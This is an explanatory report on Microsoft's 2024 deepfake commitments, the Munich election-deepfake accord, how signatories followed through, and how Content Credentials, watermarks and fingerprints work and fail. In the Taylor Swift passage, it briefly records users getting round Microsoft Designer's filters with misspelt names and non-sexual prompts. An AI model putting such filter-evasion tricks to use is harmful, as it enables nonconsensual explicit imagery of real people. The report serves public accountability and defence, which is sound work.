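# Microsoft's February 2024 posts on abusive AI-generated content and the Munich accord on election deepfakes

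## What Microsoft and the accord promised in February 2024

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Microsoft published two sets of promises about deepfakes in February 2024. The first, *Combating abusive AI-generated content* (2024), is a post of 13 February in which the company's president, Brad Smith, set out six areas of work against the abuse of AI tools in general. The second, *Meeting the moment* (2024), followed on 16 February and dealt only with elections. In it, Smith presented the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections ("the accord"), a voluntary agreement that 20 technology companies announced that day at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on international security.

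By then, convincing fakes were cheap to make. Smith said Microsoft's AI for Good Lab had used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to produce videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, neither of which he speaks.

### The fakes of the preceding months

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there began receiving calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," the voice said. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, in *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), traced the calls to a Texas company and cited an estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 calls. It also mentioned media reports, which it could not confirm, that the voice was made with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning startup that signed the accord ten days after the update.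 Steven Kramer, a political consultant, eventually admitted to paying a magician $150 for the recording and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reported that the jury cleared Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, but that he still faced a $6 million fine from the US telecoms regulator.

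Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the main pro-European candidate, appeared to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. Šimečka lost after leading in the polls, and commentators asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, judged that explanation too simple. Distrustful supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, often refused to talk to pollsters, so Šimečka's lead was probably smaller than it looked. Years of pro-Russian messaging and very low trust in government had also made voters more receptive to Fico. De Nadal and Jančárik did not try to measure how many votes the recording changed.

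The case that involved Microsoft most closely began in late January 2024, when sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift went viral on X. 404 Media, in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people used Microsoft's image generator, Designer, to make pictures of celebrities. Asked about the images on NBC, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "this is alarming and terrible". The company told GeekWire that the origin of the images was unclear and that it had strengthened its safety systems out of caution. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, Microsoft also said that it could not reproduce such images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. Users had reportedly got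 round the safeguards with misspelt names and prompts that contained no sexual words, and 404 Media confirmed that those tricks had stopped working. The reporting links Designer to the people in the channel but does not establish that the particular images that went viral were made with it.

Smith divided the industry into companies whose tools can produce deepfakes and companies that run services where people spread them, and he put Microsoft in both groups. Microsoft hosts AI models on its Azure cloud platform, makes synthetic voices, and offers image generation in Copilot, Bing and Designer. It also owns LinkedIn and a gaming network.

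### The six focus areas of 13 February

Both posts use a few terms for marking media. Provenance is information on where media came from and how people have changed it. A watermark is a signal embedded in the media itself, here one that people cannot perceive. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a piece of media and compares with a database to find the same or similar media. C2PA refers to both the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a standards body that Microsoft co-founded, and the open standard it publishes for signed provenance records, known publicly as Content Credentials. Smith acknowledged that bad actors can strip provenance information from a file, so he wanted to combine it with invisible watermarks and explore fingerprints as a fallback.

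Much of the 13 February post describes work Microsoft was already doing. Under the first area, "a strong safety architecture", Smith listed red-team analysis (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), classifiers, the blocking of abusive prompts, automated testing and rapid bans of abusive users. He wrote that Microsoft "has established a sound architecture", a generous description given the Designer affair two weeks earlier, and he promised only to keep innovating.

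The second area is provenance and watermarking. Microsoft had announced signed metadata for AI-made content at its Build conference in 2023 and was already using it in Designer's image tools in Bing and Copilot. Smith said the company was extending provenance to every Microsoft tool that creates or manipulates images, but he gave no date. Microsoft was still "actively exploring" watermarks and fingerprints.

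The third area, which covers Microsoft's own services, has the firmest language. Smith committed the company to identifying and removing deceptive and abusive content on LinkedIn, its gaming network and similar services. His examples were voice-cloning fraud, fake statements attributed to candidates, bullying and nonconsensual pornography. He did not explain how this effort would differ from those services' existing moderation.

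The remaining areas are collaboration, legislation and public education, where an outsider would find little to check. Smith pointed to Microsoft's existing work under the Christchurch Call, an international pledge against violent extremism online, and promised "new initiatives" across the industry without naming any. He offered ideas to lawmakers and called for new education programmes. Microsoft had been more specific about legislation three months earlier. In *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*, Smith and Hutson (2023) endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US bill that would prohibit materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political advertising.

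### The checkable promises of 16 February

It is easier to hold Microsoft to the second post. Besides presenting the accord, Smith made several promises on the company's own behalf:

- Content Credentials as a Service, a tool with which political candidates can sign their own media, would launch in March 2024 with a dedicated team behind it. Smith and Hutson had already announced it in November 2023 for the following spring, so the new information was the month. The tool began as a pilot.
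- A web page called Microsoft-2024 Elections would let candidates report deepfakes of themselves, "effective immediately". Smith described it as an aid to detecting deepfakes globally. In a letter to the US senator Mark Warner later that year, Microsoft (2024) described a narrower service, for deepfakes present on Microsoft's own platforms.
- An expanded Digital Safety Unit would extend the work of a team that already dealt with harm to children and violent extremism. Smith gave no staff numbers or budget.
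- Microsoft would "act quickly to remove and ban" deceptive AI election content from LinkedIn, its gaming network and other relevant services, consistent with its policies.
- It would "promptly publish" a policy setting out its standards and create a fast appeals process for users who thought it had removed their content in error.
- A new annual transparency report would cover these policies and include data on how Microsoft applied them. Smith set no date for the first one.

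Smith also said that the AI for Good Lab and the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, which tracks foreign influence operations, would work on better detection. He set no measurable target for that work.

### What the accord's text commits companies to

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) targets "Deceptive AI Election Content". The term covers convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake candidates, officials or other key figures in an election, or that misinform voters about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover text, such as a chatbot's written answer that gives a voter the wrong polling day. It also excludes "cheapfakes", which are manipulations made with ordinary editing, although the signatories acknowledged that these can serve similar purposes.

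The accord's scope is narrower still for toolmakers. It covers publicly accessible, large-scale platforms and open foundational models, as well as large social and publishing platforms. It excludes models and demos meant for research and models "primarily" for business customers. The accord plainly covers Designer and LinkedIn. It seems to exclude much of what Microsoft sells to companies through Azure, even though Smith listed Azure first when he described Microsoft as a maker of tools that can produce deepfakes. The commitments ran "through 2024".

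The 20 original signatories included the social media companies X, TikTok, Snap, Meta and LinkedIn, which signed separately from its owner, Microsoft. The AI startups OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI, Inflection AI and ElevenLabs also signed, as did the security firms McAfee and Trend Micro. The others were Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM, Adobe, Arm, Truepic and Nota. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, called the inclusion of X one of the day's biggest surprises, since Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams, and noted the absence of Midjourney, a popular image generator. Seven more companies joined later, and the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists all 27. Their businesses differ widely, and a chip designer like Arm has no social network to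 police, so the AI Elections Accord's press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), states that the commitments apply "where they are relevant" to each company's services.

The accord opens with seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. Several are qualified. For example, companies would take "reasonable precautions" to prevent deceptive content and attach provenance signals "where appropriate and technically feasible". The accord then lists eight commitments as the steps toward these goals. Smith sorted the commitments into three groups, which the table also uses.

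| Smith's group | Commitment, in brief | Words that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Making deepfakes harder to create | 1. Develop and implement technology such as classifiers, watermarks and signed metadata | "working toward" attaching machine-readable information, "as appropriate" |
| | 2. Assess models to understand how people might abuse them | only models "in scope of this accord" |
| Detecting and responding | 3. Detect the content on the company's own distribution platforms | "seeking to"; only public content that people could take for real |
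| | 4. Address what the company detects | "seeking to appropriately address" |
| | 5. Share best practices, tools and technical signals | "exploring pathways" to share tools and signals |
| Transparency and resilience | 6. Tell the public how the company handles the content | "for instance", followed by optional examples |
| | 7. Engage with civil society and academics | "continuing", through "established channels or events" |
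| | 8. Foster public awareness | "supporting efforts" |

The signatories' fifth goal was "collective efforts to evaluate and learn" from the year, but they agreed to no step that would produce such an evaluation. The closest commitment is the promise to share best practices.

Smith described the accord in firmer terms than its text uses. He wrote that its "concrete voluntary commitments" would make it harder to create deepfakes with legitimate tools, which he said meant red-team analysis, classifiers, blocked prompts, automated testing and rapid bans. That list comes almost word for word from his post of three days earlier. None of it appears in the accord's second commitment, under which companies assess their models to understand abuse better and improve their controls. Smith also wrote that the seventh commitment "obliges" the industry to keep engaging with outside experts, though the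 accord is voluntary.

Microsoft promised more on removal than the accord required. Smith committed to taking down deceptive election content, whereas a signatory could meet the accord's fourth commitment by adding a label. Some of the accord's hedging is reasonable, because detection tools make mistakes, the signatories stated that no combination of techniques "can fully mitigate risks", and platforms needed room to protect satire and documentary work. But a company can promise to scan every public upload without promising to catch every fake, and the accord contains no such promise.

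### How much of it was new

Smith presented the accord as building on the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from seven AI companies, including Microsoft, in July 2023. AGORA's copy of those commitments, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes a pledge to develop "robust technical mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI generated". That wording is stronger than the accord's "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate". Ten of the accord's 20 original signatories had joined the White House commitments by September 2023.

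The earlier White House commitments also give some idea of how well companies keep such pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed publicly by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. Microsoft scored 73.3%, the fourth-highest result, with full marks on provenance and watermarking. Fourteen companies received full marks there, many only because they made no audio or image models. A point meant that a company had published adequate evidence of a measure, and the scoring did not test how well the measure worked. Wang and colleagues also criticized the design of the commitments because nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether companies carried them out, and the accord lacks one too.

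### First reactions

Criticism began before the signing. On 13 February, Stars and Stripes (2024) carried a Washington Post story on a leaked draft. The Post described the draft as a "manifesto" that did not ban deceptive political content. On the day of the launch, Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) said the agreement largely outlined initiatives already under way. The advocacy group Accountable Tech (2024) complained that action was late: "We needed labels on AI content yesterday."

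Free Press, a group that campaigns on media policy, criticized the accord in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) by pointing to the companies' record. It had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023, including rules against false claims about the 2020 US election. The three companies had also laid off more than 40,000 people in that time, with significant cuts to moderation and safety teams. "You can't simply tech around this problem," said Free Press lawyer Nora Benavidez, who wanted human moderators who know local languages. This is a serious objection to the third and fourth commitments, because a platform needs staff to act on what its detectors flag, and no signatory promised any. It applies less to Microsoft, which was not one of the three companies.

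The Brennan Center (2024), a US law and policy institute, called the accord's pledges "entirely unenforceable" and noted that companies had no duty to report progress and outsiders had no benchmarks to measure it against. It objected to the omission of text, and found the promises unconvincing from Meta and Stability AI because they distribute models that anyone can download and run unsupervised. It proposed that each company publish a monthly report covering, among other things, the results of its risk assessments, the money and full-time staff it devoted to identifying AI content, how much content it had removed, and how many of its moderators spoke the languages of the countries holding elections. The center said, however, that the accord could make "a real difference" if companies followed through.

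Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant as a straitjacket. Smith's post was enthusiastic in places, but he called the accord "only one of the many vital steps" needed to protect elections. He wrote that the industry could not do this alone and should not try, since "no one elected any tech executive". He wanted governments to apply existing laws and write new ones. At a panel in Munich, in a series produced with Microsoft, he said that the accord would not completely solve the problem but would help "manage this new reality", as GZERO Media reported in *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the 'new reality'*. Věra Jourová of the European Commission welcomed the voluntary steps but added that Brussels would "insist on full compliance with all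 the laws", according to the Munich Security Conference (2024). In the United States, Congress had passed no law on AI in politics.

The best defence of the accord came from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, whose *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* called the criticisms "valid, but also beside the point". Bruegel argued that nobody had a complete solution to write into law and that even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections, so an agreement on what was possible was better than waiting. That is a fair answer to anyone who wanted binding global rules by the summer, but not to the Brennan Center, whose proposed monthly reports would have required no new law or technology. Bruegel itself included transparency among the things it expected even signatories without staff or research on deepfakes to manage. In 2025, after the commitments had expired,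 Just Security called them "an admirable start" but listed the lack of concrete benchmarks among their shortcomings.

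## What the companies did in 2024, and what deepfakes did to the elections

The accord created no body to check on its signatories, so the evidence on what they did in 2024 comes mostly from the companies themselves. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, obtained much of it by writing to the signatories on 14 May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024). He published replies from 19 companies on 7 August (MeriTalk, 2024). The accord's website carried a progress update in September, and the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for more information in December. Microsoft responded each time. It also described its work in its reports under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation.

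Warner saw "promising avenues" in the replies but also "areas for significant improvement", according to Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content ahead of 2024 election* (2024). Warner (2026) later called such voluntary efforts "imperfect" but counted them among the few meaningful defences available.

### Microsoft's promises, one by one

Microsoft released its tool for signing media, Content Integrity Certify, as a pilot. In its reply to Warner, the company said it was offering the tool to political campaigns in the United States and the EU, election authorities and selected news organizations. Truepic supplied the camera software for a companion app that captures signed photographs, video and audio. Smith had promised a launch in March 2024, but Microsoft gave Warner no launch date. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the deepfake challenge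 ahead of the European elections* (2024), a post of 23 May, the company had recently opened the tools to all EU campaigns and news organizations. Microsoft did not tell Warner, the accord's website or the Brennan Center how many campaigns used them. The only user it named was Arizona's secretary of state. Microsoft (2025), in an email to the Brennan Center, described him as the first chief election official to use Content Credentials as a signal of trust to voters.

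Microsoft also moved ahead with marking its own output, for which Smith had set no date. It told Warner that it was adding credentials to every image from Bing Image Creator, Designer and Copilot, and to images that business customers made through Azure OpenAI. Marking the business customers' images went beyond the accord, which exempts models meant primarily for business. Warner had also asked whether Microsoft's licence terms required companies building on its tools to use such signals, but Microsoft did not answer that part of the question.

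The page for reporting deepfakes went live in February, as promised. According to the AI Elections Accord's *Reporting Portal*, it covered Microsoft's consumer services and took complaints about fakes that could affect a candidate's campaign or mislead people about voting. Microsoft wrote in *Report March 2025* (2025), its filing under the EU code for the second half of 2024, that election authorities could use the page too. Elsewhere in the filing, Microsoft limited the page to candidates "in a national or federal election", which would leave out most local races. Microsoft described the page to Warner, to the EU and on the accord's website, but did not say how many reports it received or what it did about them.

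Microsoft adopted a policy that, in the wording it gave Warner, prohibits creating or spreading "deceptive generative AI election content", including fakes of candidates. But it did not mention the promised fast appeals process to Warner or in the progress update.

It is harder to establish whether Microsoft removed anything under the policy. The company told Warner that it acts against abusive content whether or not AI made it, which may be why it offered no separate count for AI fakes. The nearest figure is in LinkedIn's *Report March 2025* (2025), where the company reported removing 30,497 items of misinformation in the first half of 2024. That total covers all misinformation, so it does not show how many election deepfakes, if any, LinkedIn removed. LinkedIn had about 1,443 content moderators at the end of 2024, 180 of them in the EU, which partly answers Free Press's complaint that platforms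 lacked people to act on what their software flags.

Microsoft has published very little about the expanded Digital Safety Unit. In its March 2025 filing, the company wrote that the unit "will extend the work of our existing digital safety team", repeating Smith's words from thirteen months earlier. The filing's chapter on the 2024 elections does not give the unit's staff numbers or describe its election cases.

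Of its promises, Microsoft has the least to show for the annual transparency report, which Smith had said would include data on how the company applied its policies. Microsoft does publish similar data on child sexual abuse material. Its *Digital Safety Content Report* says it acted against 237,391 pieces of content and 22,651 consumer accounts in 2025. Its Responsible AI Transparency Report covers how it builds and oversees AI systems. When the Brennan Center reviewed Microsoft's replies in early 2025, it found no mention of any report on deceptive election content or its removal. Microsoft may have published such figures somewhere, but it did not point to them on any of the three occasions when it had the chance.

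Smith had promised only that his teams would work on detection, and they did. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab trained a detection model on about 200,000 examples of real and AI-made content, but Microsoft gave no error rate when it described the model to the EU. The company also gave data, staff and software to TrueMedia, a nonprofit that offered journalists free deepfake checks. TrueMedia signed the accord too, and closed in January 2025.

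Companies made less progress on sharing information about harmful content. Warner asked whether Microsoft would join a common database of harmful AI content. Microsoft replied that the existing databases for child abuse and terrorist material depend on clear, shared definitions of what is harmful, and it did not say whether it would join. Companies do disagree about what counts as a deceptive political video, but the accord had supplied a definition that all its signatories accepted.

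### Training sessions and public campaigns

Microsoft's largest reported figures were for education. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), the company reported holding more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants. Its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million engagements. Its US campaign, which had just begun, had reached six million people. In the same update, OpenAI reported that the AI education fund it had set up with Microsoft was $2 million.

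These figures measure activity, and nobody has shown what effect it had. Outside the United States, fewer than 1% of the people reached engaged with the material. By January 2025, the US campaign had produced 30 million impressions and just over 20,000 visits to official election websites, or about one visit for every 1,500 impressions. Microsoft did not report testing whether people who attended a session got better at recognizing fakes.

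Some of the counts are also doubtful. Microsoft gave the Brennan Center a total of "over three thousand" participants in January 2025, and in March it told the EU that nearly 200 sessions in 25 countries had reached over 4,300. The number of sessions went up after September while the number of participants went down. All of these totals are well above the "nearly one thousand" that Microsoft had forecast to Warner. The company also told the EU that its grants had reached 500,000 older adults. According to its email to the Brennan Center, that number comes from a charity that trains older people and distributed an AI guide among the 500,000 it serves.

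### What the other signatories reported

Fourteen companies wrote entries for the progress update, which varied greatly in substance. Journalists had linked ElevenLabs' software to the fake Biden call, and the company said it was expanding the automated tools that stop users from cloning the voices of major candidates. OpenAI had trained its systems to refuse requests for images of real people. YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI content and put a more prominent label on election videos. LG AI Research wrote mainly about an office assistant that cites its sources and about courses in AI ethics. X, Snap, Amazon and Stability AI did not contribute.

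One change, however, made AI labels less visible. Less than two months before the US election, Meta announced in its entry that it was moving the "AI info" label from the post itself to the post's menu for content that AI had only edited.

### The Brennan Center's scores

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is the closest thing to an audit of the accord. Companies had three chances to report on their work (Warner's letter, the progress update and the center's own request). For each one, the center rated whether a company's account showed that it had met, partly met or not met each of the eight commitments, leaving out any that did not apply to the company's business. The final score for each commitment was the best of the three ratings. The center accepted the companies' accounts as true without checking them.

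It found that 85 percent of companies gave Warner some information, while 12 replied to the center itself. Across the three occasions, companies addressed 66.4 percent of the commitments on average. Microsoft was one of six that responded every time. The Brennan Center gave it and LinkedIn these composite scores:

| Commitment | Microsoft | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology such as credentials | Met | Met |
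| 2. Assess models for risk | Not met | Not met |
| 3. Detect deceptive content | Met | Met |
| 4. Address deceptive content | Met | Partly met |
| 5. Share practices and tools | Met | Not met |
| 6. Be transparent with the public | Partly met | Not met |
| 7. Engage with civil society | Met | Not met |
| 8. Foster public awareness | Met | Not met |

Microsoft did well compared with the rest of the group, though Meta did slightly better, meeting six commitments and partly meeting two. NetApp, a data storage company that joined after the launch, submitted nothing and failed all eight.

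A score like this measures how fully a company reported on its own work. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) also used "not met" when a company gave no information, and 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report. Microsoft failed on risk assessment because it told neither Warner nor the center about any. Yet in its March 2025 filing to the EU, Microsoft listed red-team tests and "comprehensive risk assessments" for elections among Bing's measures. It probably did more than its score suggests, at least for Bing, although its list of measures includes no results.

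The same caution applies to the good marks. The center credited Microsoft with meeting the fourth commitment for its written policy and Bing's links to voting information, though Microsoft cited no fake that it had removed. LinkedIn scored poorly partly because of the center's method. Microsoft said it was replying for LinkedIn too, but LinkedIn had signed separately, so the center credited it only where the replies named it. Microsoft's grants and training therefore did not raise LinkedIn's score. Still, LinkedIn wrote its own entry for the progress update and left out six of the eight commitments.

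### What deepfakes did to the elections

The Brennan Center knew of no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of any major election in 2024. Researchers who counted individual cases reached a similar conclusion. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. In a November follow-up that covered the United States, Stockwell and colleagues found no evidence that such cases had measurably affected the presidential result. They did find that AI disinformation and deepfakes amplified false stories already in circulation and that some candidates repeated the content.

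Such counts include only fakes that somebody noticed and exposed, so they could easily miss a recording that circulated in private chat groups. They also cannot show how many votes a fake changed, a question that De Nadal and Jančárik left open for Slovakia too.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for instance, openly used an AI clone of it to address supporters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

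They concluded that the supply of convincing fakes matters less than the demand for them. People tend to accept and share false stories that suit what they already believe, even if the stories are poorly made. The price comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because it only covers the price of a single fake. A national campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for one video, but that price is a real obstacle for someone who wants a different video for each of a thousand local races.

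Figures from Meta also suggest that AI played a small role. The company reported in December 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. That percentage covers only items the fact-checkers chose to examine, and it would miss any fakes they took for real. It also does not measure how many people saw the AI content.

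Fake voice recordings and partly altered clips are the most likely to be taken for real. Microsoft's threat analysts judged during 2024 that AI audio had more impact than AI video, and that genuine material altered with AI worked better than wholly synthetic material. Smith had mentioned one such case in his February post, in which a Russian state-sponsored operation spliced fake audio into real news videos. McAfee wrote in its entry for the progress update that most deepfake videos misled people mainly through AI audio, so it built its first detector for audio.

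Microsoft's defences were poorly suited to this pattern. Microsoft described its AI for Good model as covering images and video. LinkedIn's detector could tell real profile photographs from generated faces, which is useful against fake accounts but not against a real clip with a cloned voice. The most notorious American fake of the year, the Biden robocall, was delivered by telephone, so no signatory's content moderators could have seen it.

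### Whether the safeguards made the difference

In its March 2025 filing, Microsoft said it believed the accord had "contributed to the limited impact" of deceptive AI content in elections across the EU. Some evidence supports this. Meta said its image generator had refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of the main US candidates and President Biden in the month before election day, and ElevenLabs and OpenAI also had restrictions. Some of those refusals must have prevented fakes that people would have posted.

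But a refused request is weak evidence that a deception was prevented. Many of the people asking wanted a joke, and the others could use another tool. In August 2024 X, a signatory, began offering an image generator that readily drew Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. If refusals by other tools had been preventing many damaging fakes, some should have appeared once X's generator was available. Many pictures followed, but Stockwell and colleagues found no measurable effect on the election result. This is only a rough test, since it concerns still images and one country.

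Older methods of deception also still worked well enough. The News Literacy Project, a US nonprofit, found that cheapfakes appeared about seven times as often as AI-made content in the election misinformation it tracked, and the accord did not cover them. Microsoft's analysts wrote in August 2024 that many foreign operations had tried AI and then gone back to simple edits, misleading captions and borrowed logos. Smith testified to Warner's committee on 18 September (*Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*, 2024), just after Microsoft had linked a Russian group to a video that used an actor to falsely accuse Harris of a hit-and-run. In December, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok, but deepfakes were not central to that case either.

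On this evidence, low demand for AI fakes and the ease of doing without them explain more of the outcome than the accord does. The safeguards may still have helped a little, and the companies have the data that could show how much. They would need to publish how many deceptive fakes they found, how many people had seen each one before the companies acted, and how many came from their own tools. Microsoft could start by publishing the number of reports candidates sent to its election page.

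## How Content Credentials work, and what Microsoft's own study found

Content Credentials were Microsoft's main way of marking AI images when Smith wrote his posts in February 2024. Two years later, twelve Microsoft employees published *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how far such marks can be trusted. It examines signed provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints for images, audio and video, and discusses their weaknesses in much more depth than Smith did.

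### How a file gets its credentials

A program that supports the C2PA standard, such as an image generator, marks a file in three steps. The viewer's software then checks the file.

1. The program writes down statements about the file, called assertions. They can include which tool made the image, when, and whether someone used AI to change part of it.
2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the exact data in the file, and puts it in the record with the assertions. Any change to the image produces a different hash.
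3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate from a recognized authority ties that key to a particular company or product. The signed record is the manifest, and it normally travels inside the file.
4. The viewer's software, called a validator, looks for the manifest, checks the signature, and checks that the certificate appears on a list of trusted signers. It then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

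If everything matches, the viewer knows who signed the record and that neither the record nor the image has changed since. The match does not prove that the assertions are accurate or that the picture is truthful. A camera will put a valid signature on a photograph of a staged scene, and a dishonest signer can attach a false history to an old file. How much a viewer can rely on a signature therefore depends on how much they trust the signer. Signed records are still an improvement on the older Exif data that cameras write into photographs, which is unsigned and which anyone can edit.

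The operator of an AI image generator can sign an image, embed a watermark containing an identification number, and keep a copy of the manifest in a database. If nobody alters the file, the validator finds the manifest, accepts the signature and gets a matching hash. It can then report that AI made the image and which company signed it, without needing the watermark.

If someone crops the image in a program that does not support C2PA, the manifest may still be there, but the hash no longer matches, so the validator cannot authenticate the picture. The mismatch does not show whether the change was a harmless crop or a swapped face. An editing program that supports the standard avoids the problem by recording the edit and signing the file again.

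If someone instead uploads the original image to a social media site that drops the manifest, the watermark can lead back to the stored copy, because it is part of the picture. The validator reads the identification number from the watermark, fetches the manifest and compares hashes. If the site removed only the manifest, the hashes match and the result is as reliable as it was for the intact file. If the site also compressed or resized the picture, the hashes do not match, and the watermark suggests only that the picture derives from the one on record. Sites routinely compress pictures, so the watermark will often provide only this weaker evidence. Detectors can also miss a watermark or report one that isn't there, and skilled attackers can remove or forge one.

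Fingerprints are weaker evidence. Engineers design them to stay the same through small edits so that software can recognize a compressed copy. As a result, two different pictures can produce the same fingerprint, and a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, which adds to the cost of an expensive database. Fingerprints work well for finding copies of known child abuse images, where a platform only needs to check whether a file resembles one on a list. For provenance, the study recommends them to forensic investigators but not as a basis for public labels.

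### The 60 combinations

Young and colleagues listed the results a validator could get from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint in turn, to find out when the three methods together give a reliable answer. Of the 60 possible combinations, 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one its signer had marked.

| Result of the manifest check | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
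| Manifest present, hash matches | 16 | 16 |
| Manifest present, hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| No manifest | 22 | 2 |

Four of the high-confidence combinations had no matching manifest in the file, but a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence. Of the 40 combinations that didn't give high confidence, 28 gave low confidence and 12 allowed no conclusion about the file's origin.

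The team worked through possible outcomes on paper and did not measure how often each one occurs, so "20 out of 60" is not a success rate. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* incorrectly described the team as having tested 60 combinations of methods under realistic attacks. The team expects most files to yield no usable mark until C2PA becomes more common. The team also assumed good conditions, in which a company makes and signs the media in a secure data centre, uses all three methods and links them in its databases.

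### Attacks that reverse the label

A validator can work as designed and still mislead people. Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, gave an example in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. A genuine photograph shows a stadium full of home supporters, and fans of the away team claim that the crowd is fake. One of them uses AI to make a trivial edit in a corner. Current methods would then label the photograph as AI-generated, which would appear to confirm the false claim. The same trick would work on a photograph of a campaign rally. The study's remedy is to show viewers which part of the image changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original.

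Attackers can also do the reverse and sign a false claim that a camera took an AI-made picture. Validators can reject a stolen certificate once someone has reported the theft, but until then even a thorough one may accept the fake as authentic. C2PA started a programme in 2025 to certify products and maintain a list of trusted signers, and version 2.3 of its standard introduced certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is. Attackers can also change the date in unsigned metadata to present an old disaster as a new one. Validators can avoid displaying such false information by ignoring unsigned metadata.

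Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, because whoever controls the device may be able to make it sign false statements. Personal computers are the hardest to secure, since their owners can usually change any program on them. Phones are better protected, because Android and iOS can shield the signing software even from the phone's owner. For cameras, Young and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of the hardware that isolate the signing process from other software.

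This matters most for people who record abuses in places with poor internet access or with cheap equipment. Their genuine footage may lack a trustworthy mark, and viewers who get used to credentials may start to doubt anything without them. A signature can also expose the person who made the recording. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes work on methods, including an open-source prototype, that would let viewers verify a file without learning the signer's identity.

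Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers, including states, to be able to defeat all three methods even when companies use the best available versions. Anyone can also avoid marks by making a fake with an open-source model that does not add them. Companies then have to rely on AI detectors. The researchers speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on content from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors scored below 70% on difficult material. They point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, so the fakes it misses do more damage.

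The study supports Smith's 2024 idea of using watermarks as a back-up for stripped provenance data, but gives much less support to fingerprints. Its findings are less encouraging for elections, because Smith's own example of a spliced news video came from a Russian state-sponsored operation, the kind of opponent that, according to the study, can be expected to get through. Marks are more useful against amateurs, and for honest publishers who want to show that their material is genuine. The Decoder reported that Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who was not involved in the study, thought adoption across the industry would make deception "significantly harder" but would not stop states or skilled individuals.

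### What viewers should see

Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping weaker signals for forensic investigators. Any weaker result shown to the public should look clearly different. Withholding weaker results would prevent many false labels, including some that attackers cause deliberately, but it would also leave many AI images unlabelled, such as a picture whose watermark survived an upload but whose hash did not. The researchers accept this trade-off and suggest that validators may eventually need to tell people when they cannot determine where a file came from.

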